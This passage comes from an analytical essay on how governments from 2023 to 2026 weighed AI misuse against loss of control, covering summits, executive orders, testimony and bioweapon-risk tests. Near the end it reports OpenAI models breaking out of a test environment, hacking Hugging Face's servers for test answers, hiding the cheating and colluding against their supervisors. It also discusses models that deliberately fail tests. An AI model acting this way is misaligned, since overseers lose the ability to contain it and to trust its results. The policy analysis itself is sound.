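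Annex B also attached rough probabilities to words. Officials forecast that terrorists would "almost certainly" (at least 95%) still depend on physical supply chains for sophisticated attacks, and that AI was "unlikely" (25 to 35%) to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Both forecasts have held up well. AI agents did most of the work in the large attack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, but people still directed such operations. The ranking was also good, because observed misuse has since grown fastest in hacking.

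The third paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), considered the distant future. The Government Office for Science had consulted more than 50 experts, whose estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to never. *Future risks of frontier AI* found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, an AI system would have to outpace attempts to contain it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

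They nevertheless concluded that "a focus on the concept of AGI may not be productive". They reasoned that a model's danger comes from what it can do and how people use it, and that a model could be far better than people at one dangerous task and still be worse at many others. They also warned that many of the people predicting imminent AGI had a commercial interest in it. So at least one government had an intellectual reason to move away from the concept of AGI, apart from any new finding about misuse or judgment about what ministers would accept. This reasoning also supported writing rules about capabilities, which would cover loss of control as well.

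### Misuse and loss of control at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration attributes the substantial risks of frontier AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It later refers to serious, even catastrophic, harm that could be "either deliberate or unintentional", and does not rank one above the other.

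The signatories named domains more selectively. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier AI might amplify risks such as disinformation. Ho and colleagues had put these three kinds of misuse first. But an uncontrolled system might also use hacking and biotechnology, and the signatories attached their concern to both misuse and "issues of control". They did not use the words superintelligence, extinction or AGI.

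Misuse was more prominent outside the declaration. The first roundtable in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) covered misuse of recent and next-generation models, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes the subject as misuse mainly by non-state actors and identifies biosecurity as an area governments were already focusing on. Security Council members, by contrast, had also complained about what states might do with AI.

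The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ with each country's circumstances. They also agreed to cooperate through existing forums and further summits, but none took on a duty that another country could enforce.

The summit also led Britain to launch its AI Safety Institute so that the government could test models itself, and Bengio agreed to lead a report on the state of the science, ministers told the UK Parliament. The report is the nearest governments came to the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues had proposed. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta recognized the importance of working together on testing. China had signed the declaration but was not among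 the ten countries.

### New governments and new names

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A second order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The definition of a dual-use foundation model and the duty to report on such models had rested on the president's authority alone, so the next president could remove them by issuing another order.

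Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute a few weeks later. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced the Conservatives, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a press release, the government announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

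Every example in Kyle's letter was misuse, so the new name seems to complete the shift to that framing. But according to Computer Weekly, the government also ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, and that was the change critics noticed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, was among those who objected, while Kyle insisted that the renamed institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune.

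Kyle seems to have been right about loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published after the change, covers tests of how well models act autonomously, along with tests of chemistry and biology. The institute also reported Claude Mythos 5's unauthorized actions on the internet. Ministers promoted the institute with examples of crime and terrorism, but its researchers continued to study systems that might escape control.

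The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and also look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the center, described it as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems.

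"Demonstrable" is an awkward description of the risks on Lutnick's list. In June 2025 nobody had shown in a laboratory that a model helped beginners make a biological agent, and Hong and colleagues' trial that summer did not change this. Researchers had by then demonstrated some deceptive behavior in models. The existing agencies and laws for weapons and hacking separated the listed risks from loss of control at least as much as the strength of the evidence did. Both institutes' new names omitted "safety", but the institutes worked on weapons and cyberattacks before and after the change.

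### The June 2026 order

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which introduced the term "covered frontier model". Officials were to build a secret set of tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would set the score at which a model qualified. The definition has no threshold of computing power, and it omits biology and evasion of human control, which were both part of the 2023 definition.

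Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get it early. This is meant to let hospitals, banks and utilities find and repair weaknesses before attackers use the same model to exploit them. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate these repairs, and told prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

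All access under the order is voluntary, and nothing in it may be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the White House had postponed a signing two weeks earlier over worries about overregulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, and that the new order treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools.

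Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. These controls restrict companies far more than Biden's reporting duty did, but they come from trade law, not from any AI rule that the 2023 debate produced.

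### How much became binding?

| Text | Legal force | Misuse it names | Loss of control it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | Weapons and hacking | Self-replication |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Voluntary | Weapons, hacking and disinformation | Self-replication, and models that train other models |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Compulsory reporting, until January 2025 | Weapons and hacking, with disinformation treated separately | Evasion of human control, and self-replication |
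| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political statement | Hacking, biotechnology and disinformation | "Issues of control" |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Voluntary early access | Hacking | None |

Governments took much more from the 2023 proposals' lists of dangers than from their designs for institutions. None of these policy texts created an international body with inspectors, certified a country's regulation or made a developer get a license. The most durable results were two national government bodies with staff who can test models. Each has outlasted a change of government in its country.

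Shevlane and colleagues had recommended testing for abilities that matter to both misuse and loss of control, and the 2023 texts mostly followed that recommendation. A government concerned only about terrorists would still have acquired much of what it needed to study loss of control.

But Shevlane and colleagues also wanted tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm, which is barely relevant to misuse because the bad intention comes from the user. The 2026 order illustrates the difference. A test of hacking ability would probably have picked out Claude Mythos 5 but would not have revealed the model's tendency to explain away evidence that its target was real.

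## Was misuse emphasised because it persuades governments?

Misuse was emphasised partly because it persuades governments. In July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told US senators in writing that long-term risks were hard to approach in policy, and that working on nearer ones might be the best way to prepare. But he also described the long-term risks to them, along with new findings about biology. Some politicians in 2023 plainly did want to hear about AI escaping human control, which weakens the explanation that misuse was chosen to persuade them. A more practical reason to start with misuse may have been that officials could test the models on the market but could not test a superintelligence.

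### Amodei's reasons for starting with biology

Amodei grouped AI's risks by how soon he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, were already present or soon would be. Medium-term risks were two to three years away and came mainly from people misusing models that had become much better at science. Long-term risks came from autonomous systems that people might struggle to control and that could, at the extreme, threaten humanity.

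He wrote that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but were "at least potentially real", and reminded the senators that he had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. He said he would concentrate on other risks because the "abstract and distant nature" of the long-term ones made them hard to address through policy. Anthropic thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them".

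This is the best single piece of evidence for the convenience explanation. But "hard to approach" is about persuasion only if it means that senators would not take the subject seriously. The remark about science fiction suggests this reading, but the phrase could also mean that nobody knew what rule to write, because there was no system to inspect and no agreed way to measure the danger.

In the same testimony, Amodei gave a different reason for putting misuse first. He wanted tests for the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials to have top priority because of these risks' "mix of imminence and severity". He said that since its study of biology, Anthropic had trained its models to refuse more of the dangerous requests and built systems to catch users who made them. Anthropic would have had less reason to make these changes if it had cared about biology only as a talking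 point.

In his policy proposals, he seems more worried about control. He wanted every new and more powerful model to pass safety tests during development and again before release. The tests could cover a system's capacity to escape control, which would begin "to get a handle on the risks of future systems". He conceded that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He attributed the expected slowdown to the difficulty of controlling AI systems, not to the threat of misuse. So misuse came first in his argument, but the long-term danger shaped much of what he asked for.

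*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that when Amodei spoke at the hearing, he mentioned the long-term risks in half a sentence and left out the remark about practice. He was probably not trying to conceal anything, because Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had just said that he had read each witness's testimony. Anthropic's deeper worry was also public. Axios (2023) mentioned that day a recent *New York Times* article that had called the company the "White-Hot Center of AI Doomerism".

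### What the senators wanted to talk about

Blumenthal opened the hearing by talking about machines out of control, which is evidence against the idea that misuse was the easier case to put to governments. He said that what "rivets their attention" when he talked to people in Connecticut about AI was "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control". He wanted a new agency that would invest in countermeasures against such machines, including any programmed to resist being turned off.

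The other two witnesses put the case to him directly. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described a decade of research on how people could forever keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. Yoshua Bengio spoke of losing control of superhuman AI and said human-level AI might be only a few years away. Both men risked sounding like science fiction, but the chairman thanked them for "objective fact-based views". In December the Senate held a forum titled "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

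Still, Blumenthal soon moved on to job losses, which he called more common. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, listed his priorities as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security", and said the true nightmare was a world in which two or three companies controlled AI. Pathogens fit under national security, but Hawley's list did not include human extinction. Amy Klobuchar was most interested in faked election advertisements. Amodei was clearly writing for this audience when he called the biological danger a grave threat to US national security and presented his proposals as a way to keep America's lead over its adversaries.

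Congress had also dealt with something like AI misuse before. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) describes how Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to ban publishing bomb recipes on the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Congress eventually banned sharing them in narrow circumstances, apparently to little effect. A chatbot that explains how to make a virus is a familiar problem to anyone who remembers that debate. But Semafor pointed out that homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people, while nobody had yet used AI to make a biological weapon.

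### Matheny's warning came before GPT-4

One warning to Congress came too early for new evidence to explain it. On 8 March 2023 Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, testified to the Senate's homeland security committee. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), named three dangers: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation attacks, and "the design of advanced biological weapons". These are roughly the harms that Ho and colleagues put first in July. OpenAI announced GPT-4 six days after Matheny spoke, and the MIT students did not publish their exercise until June.

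Matheny cited no study of a chatbot. His footnotes are about America's lead in AI, China's plans and the military uses of the technology. He had served on the National Security Council and run an agency that develops technology for US intelligence, so he may have known things he could not cite. But he warned Congress about all three kinds of misuse before anyone had published findings on how general-purpose models might help with biology.

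Matheny also described a different danger from the one in most of the later proposals. He asked for more spending on biodefense because AI might help design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". Sandbrink later attributed that risk mainly to biological design tools, so the MIT exercise with chatbots would not have been good evidence for Matheny's claim even if it had existed then.

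A statement Matheny made eight days earlier suggests where his concern came from. In *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, he warned about synthetic biology and AI as separate threats. He said synthetic biology could let a state, group or individual build new viruses that killed many millions of people, and that AI could produce cyber weapons and disinformation. The two statements share much of their wording, including a nearly identical list of reasons why these technologies are hard for intelligence agencies to follow. But in his statement to the Senate, which had asked only about AI, he presented engineered viruses as a risk of AI.

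I would not read much strategy into this, and neither would most people who have had to rewrite a talk for a new audience.

Someone who already feared engineered pandemics, and who had to speak about AI, would naturally mention that AI could help cause them. The warning is therefore older than either explanation implies. Grant Wilson had wanted a treaty on engineered viruses ten years earlier, for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

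Matheny otherwise fits the convenience explanation well. Politico described him as a luminary of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with existential risk from AI, yet neither of his statements mentions superintelligence or extinction. If he was keeping quiet about them, it wasn't for long. By October he had recommended policies on long-term AI risks to another House committee and in the *Washington Post*.

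### The box of test tubes

The most theatrical attempt to persuade a government took place in April 2023, when Rocco Casagrande entered the White House grounds with a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, assembled correctly, would make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, ran Gryphon Scientific, a research firm that Anthropic had hired to test its models. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the visit, and the summary of Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* gives the date.

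Accounts differ on which chatbot was used and who prepared the box. In a longer extract of the Bloomberg story, quoted in Chemjobber's blog post *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), Anthropic's Claude suggested the pathogen and gave tips on buying the materials. Casagrande asked Kevin Esvelt, the MIT professor who had worked on the classroom exercise, to buy the synthetic DNA, then assembled the box himself. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help, filled the test tubes and packed the box for a colleague to carry. Casagrande and Esvelt may have used both chatbots.

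Chemjobber's post begins "God it's easy to fool non-scientists" and suggests that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak or a strawberry plant, since those contain DNA too. This is unfair, because neither contains the genetic sequence of a pandemic virus. It is alarming that a supplier would sell such a sequence, but that is a problem with suppliers rather than with AI. The box made the danger vivid but did not show how much AI had added to it, because an expert placed the order and could have found out what to buy without a chatbot. Nobody assembled the pathogen either, which is the step at which most of the beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial later failed.

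Casagrande had better evidence than the box contained, but he did not describe it publicly until December. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), he explained that his firm had been testing models since February. His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models often made mistakes, but they answered almost all of the questions accurately at least once, and some critical ones nearly every time.

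To study the trend, his team then worked with the developers to put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that a study a year earlier would have found little risk, and that one a year later might find models that could really help an attacker. This is a much better basis for a forecast than counting chips, as Amodei had done in front of the senators, because it measured how well models answered questions. But it did not measure whether a beginner could use the answers, and Casagrande said nobody had yet run a large enough comparison with other sources of information.

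These tests are the strongest support for the evidence explanation. They began before any of the 2023 proposals appeared, and Casagrande wrote that the results left him "surprised and dismayed", which suggests they changed his mind. Anthropic was paying his firm, and he had an interest in further work of this kind, but the same would be true of most people qualified to do it.

The briefing's influence on policy is uncertain. In its podcast summary, Bloomberg credits the briefing with alarming officials and alerting them to the danger. Six months later, President Biden's executive order on AI included rules on screening synthetic DNA. CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, thought their inclusion might surprise readers. The rules match the weakness that the box exposed, but no public account traces them to the briefing, and Soice and colleagues had also recommended DNA screening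 in June. Esvelt helped with the box, the classroom exercise and the study of Llama 2, so officials who consulted several sources may have heard from him more than once.

### The advisers Politico investigated

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had also paid for several of the papers on AI and biology. In 2022 the foundation had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. By the time of the article, Horizon was paying more than a dozen people to work on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal also had one,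 who had come straight from OpenAI.

The critics quoted in Politico accused this network of talking too much about extinction. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called its concerns "speculative science fiction". Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that they would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. If the advisers had switched from superintelligence to pathogens to make themselves more acceptable, the change had not won over these critics.

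The article also treats biosecurity as part of the same agenda, calling it "a closely related issue". Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, testified in September about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones, and Senator Mitt Romney said that Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The important distinction for both the network and its critics was between catastrophes, including bioweapons and superintelligence, and the everyday harms of existing systems. An adviser who wanted only to please Congress would probably have picked jobs or children's safety, as Hawley had.

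A more serious complaint concerns funding. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to be spent as Matheny saw fit. Both grants came after his March testimony, so they can't have paid for it. But his connection with the foundation was older. He was the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely and which received $55 million before it opened in 2019.

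The organizations denied that funding had shaped their advice. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term risks. According to a Google document from August 2022, the program would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, but it also valued ideological diversity. RAND's spokesperson said strict rules kept funders from influencing its conclusions. Both Horizon and its critics attributed the fellows' importance to Washington's shortage of technical staff.

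This shows that people worried about catastrophe had unusual access to lawmakers, but not that they chose misuse as a disguise. That access also weakens one piece of evidence against the convenience explanation, because Blumenthal's interest in machines out of control may have come from advisers like these as well as from his Connecticut voters.

### Who gained from the rules?

AI companies could have had commercial reasons to stress danger. Raji argued that a licensing system would favor the few companies able to comply with it. OpenAI and Anthropic would have been the obvious beneficiaries, and both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's officers sat on the company's board.

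Emphasising misuse is commercially useful to companies with closed models in a way that emphasising extinction is not. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models they keep on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and ban users. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither. If the main danger is a stranger asking a model for a virus, the resulting rules will restrict open models most, and these compete with the closed ones. In his testimony, Amodei listed the "uncontrolled release" of a model alongside theft as a weakness in the supply chain, and warned that bad actors might repurpose open models once they were powerful enough.

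Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that licensing would do the opposite of what Raji feared, because the rules would apply to the most powerful models and so burden rich companies, not start-ups. This is right as long as start-ups build weaker models, but one that was trying to catch up would face the same rules. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropic work. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, had written in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A month later, however, Amodei asked for a law under which no powerful model could be released until it had passed a set of tests, which is hard to distinguish from licensing.

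The commercial argument is plausible but explains less than it first seems to. Raji and others used it against warnings of extinction, where it works equally well, because a government afraid of superintelligence would also want to limit who could build one. It therefore can't explain why writers moved from superintelligence to misuse, except in the case of open models. The companies' case against open models also had independent support, since Gopal and colleagues, who weren't selling a chatbot, showed how cheaply anyone could remove Llama 2's safeguards.

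### What the same people did later

If people had emphasised misuse only to get attention, they would have had little reason to publish evidence against it. RAND published such evidence in January 2024, reporting that teams playing terrorists had gained nothing measurable from using chatbots. The result was inconvenient for RAND's president, for its funder and for Casagrande, whose firm had helped run the study. A month earlier, Casagrande had told senators that, in the preliminary results, teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better. The published scores did not support that claim.

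RAND published the result when it could have delayed it further or buried it, which counts against a cynical reading of the timing. A cynic could still point out that the result came out after the executive order and the Bletchley summit. Semafor had noted in November that the experiment most likely to settle the question was still unpublished.

The heads of the AI companies also kept raising extinction after they had the attention of governments. In September 2026 Amodei told the UN Security Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman told it that "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei also asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, the request that made the headline of *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2023 he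 had likewise warned about the largest danger and asked for action on a nearer one.

This looks like a view about what governments can do more than about what they are willing to hear. His concern about biology also seems sincere. In a January 2026 essay quoted by The New York Times, he called it "by far the area I'm most worried about" because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defending against it.

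The case for guarding against misuse has not been especially easy to win, at least in Washington. President Trump's administration removed all the staff of the White House office for pandemic preparedness, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also closed the National Security Council's health security unit. The New York Times reports that federal budget requests for biodefense fell by nearly half in 2025. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, writes that a bipartisan bill to expand DNA screening had not moved since January.

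By late September 2026, superintelligence had become a more acceptable political topic, but rules to govern it were no easier to secure. At a ceremony at the end of that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which covers biosecurity among other risks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A few days earlier, the same administration had told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason for new global institutions.

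None of this proves what people expected in 2023. Amodei could have chosen biology because he mistakenly thought it would persuade senators.

### Something to test

The third explanation is that by 2023 regulators could test existing models for misuse, but could not test a superintelligence. In 2016 Castel and Castel could only imagine the machines they wanted to license. After ChatGPT, an official who worried about pathogens could hire a biologist to ask a model several dozen questions, and to repeat them when the next version came out. Casagrande tested a model in this way.

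The experience of Panjabi, who was responsible for biosecurity at the White House in 2023, shows why this matters to officials. That year bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, and the national security adviser wanted to know whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait. They had agreed beforehand that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms did not show it. He now wants similar triggers for AI, each tied to an action. One would be evidence that somebody without advanced training had used a model to solve laboratory problems that previously required an expert. Naming an observation that should trigger a response to superintelligence is much harder, and people who try usually end up with tests of existing models.

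If writers and officials wanted subjects they could test, they should have kept the testable parts of the loss-of-control problem, and they did. Amodei wanted to measure whether systems could escape control, and the companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to test whether models could copy themselves. The convenience explanation does not predict this, because self-replication would have been an odd subject to keep if subjects were chosen only for their appeal to politicians.

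But testability alone can't explain why pathogens came first. Researchers had been measuring bias and factual errors for years, and both are far easier to measure than knowledge of biological weapons. The choice of biology makes sense only if severity also counted, as it did for Amodei. Testability also doesn't explain Matheny's testimony, since he warned of AI-designed pathogens without proposing to test a model for them.

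| Explanation | Prediction | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | New findings came before the warnings | Partly. Casagrande's tests began in February 2023, but Matheny cited no findings in March |
| Evidence | The findings would have persuaded a careful reader at the time | Not the published ones. The private tests were better, but lacked a comparison with the internet |
| Convenience | People who feared superintelligence spoke to governments mainly about misuse | Yes for Amodei, but not for Russell or Bengio |
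| Convenience | They played down the larger fear | Mostly no. The company heads had signed the extinction statement |
| Convenience | Politicians cared more about misuse | Not clearly. Blumenthal began with machines out of control |
| Commercial interest | Companies asked for rules that would burden rivals more | Partly, for open models, though Amodei accepted a slowdown that would affect Anthropic too |
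| Something to test | Measurable signs of loss of control stayed on the list | Yes |
| Something to test | The harms that are easiest to measure came first | No |

Private documents might separate these motives better than testimony can. Politico obtained an email of 19 April 2023 in which Alstott attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained the request by saying that the proposal was not yet final. The proposal's stated aim was to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, which would help equally against a terrorist using a stolen model and a race to build a system nobody could control.

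## Did the focus on misuse displace work on superintelligence?

The focus on misuse did not stop people from working on the risks of superintelligence. Researchers and campaigners kept proposing bans and treaties, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence. But most of the rules governments wrote do little about a model that acts on its own inside the company that built it. Some critics worried instead that warnings of catastrophe, whether from terrorists or from machines, drew attention away from the harm AI was already causing.

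### The complaint about distraction

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal *Nature*, gave two reasons for objecting to talk of doomsday. The first was that the idea of an all-powerful machine would make countries race to build one, which would bring technology companies investment and weaken the case for regulating them. The second was that it would let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

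The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* had similarly argued in May that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" did a disservice to people whom AI was already affecting. It also objected to AI's environmental impact, including the estimated 360,000 gallons of water a medium-sized data center uses each day for cooling.

*Nature*'s fear of a race looks reasonable in hindsight. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That month Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took a warning from Anthropic seriously but did not want it used as a pretext to entrench American companies or escalate the rivalry with China.

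Some researchers denied that work on AI's current problems and work on extinction risk distracted from each other. In August 2023 Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could also help prevent extinction.

### Three survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

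In each experiment, one group read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Another group read five about immediate harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then answered one or more of three questions about each kind of harm: how capable AI was of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. Only the third experiment included all three questions.

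Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas those ratings should have fallen if the reading had distracted people from such harms. The 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

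One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The third experiment, which was larger, did not find this drop.

Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd if they were thinking of human extinction. Their answers may reflect general unease more than a considered judgment of how bad each outcome would be.

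The experiments are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias. But people answering a survey can worry about every risk at once, while governments have to divide limited money and parliamentary time among them. When Britain renamed its AI institute in 2025, ministers created a team on criminal misuse and ruled out work on bias. This is much closer to what the critics feared, and ministers justified it by citing crime and weapons, not extinction. A pandemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help also doesn't clearly fit either of Hoes and Gilardi's two categories.

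Campaigners have struggled to get the public to care about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. None of these is a form of misuse, so someone who only wanted to raise public concern would probably not have chosen pathogens either.

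### What rules against misuse leave out

Most safeguards against misuse limit who can use a model or what they can use it for. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, ban a user, or offer its strongest version only to customers it has checked. These measures do little to prevent a model from causing harm that no user asked for.

*谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言 [Zhong Yan], 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, took a test of hacking ability in July 2026. OpenAI's researchers had relaxed the models' safeguards but had not given them direct internet access. The models exploited a flaw to get online and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test. They then broke into its servers to look for it. Zhong compares them to a student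 who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand AI agents took part in the incident. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. Anthropic had found no concealment in its own incidents that summer, so this incident came closer to a loss of control. Banning a malicious user would not have prevented it, because OpenAI was the only user.

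Zhong concludes that even if a developer could guarantee that everything a model says is safe, its actions might still be dangerous, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps in a way its designers never imagined. This is a serious problem for safeguards that check one request or answer at a time.

Supporters of the existing rules can reply that testing, security and reporting help against both misuse and superintelligence. A hacking test measures both how useful a model would be to criminals and whether it could break out of a restricted network. Protecting a model's weights from thieves may also make it harder for the model to send out a copy of itself. If companies have to report large training runs, officials learn which models are coming, whichever danger they are worried about.

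This reply is right about much of the information officials need, but rules written for misuse often apply too late. Barring theft, outsiders can misuse a model only after its release, while a model can act on its own as soon as its developer runs it. Early access under the US order of June 2026 starts only shortly before a release, but when models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had not yet released one of them. A duty to report such incidents also helps only once the company notices them. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

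Tests for loss of control are also harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless in practice. He suggests more convincing tests, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. But inferring safety from failure assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognized the test could deliberately fail despite having the dangerous ability. No one can run a full trial of loss of control either, because that would mean letting it happen.

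The biggest difference between misuse and superintelligence is what officials can do about a bad test result. If a model could help somebody make a virus, its developer can add filters or restrict who uses it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that superintelligence has no comparable fix, because nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". Inspectors therefore couldn't require such a fix. This objection is weaker for current models, since better isolation would probably have prevented most of the incidents of 2026.

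### The treaties and the statement of 2025

The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 treats misuse and loss of control together. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of the companies' information security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

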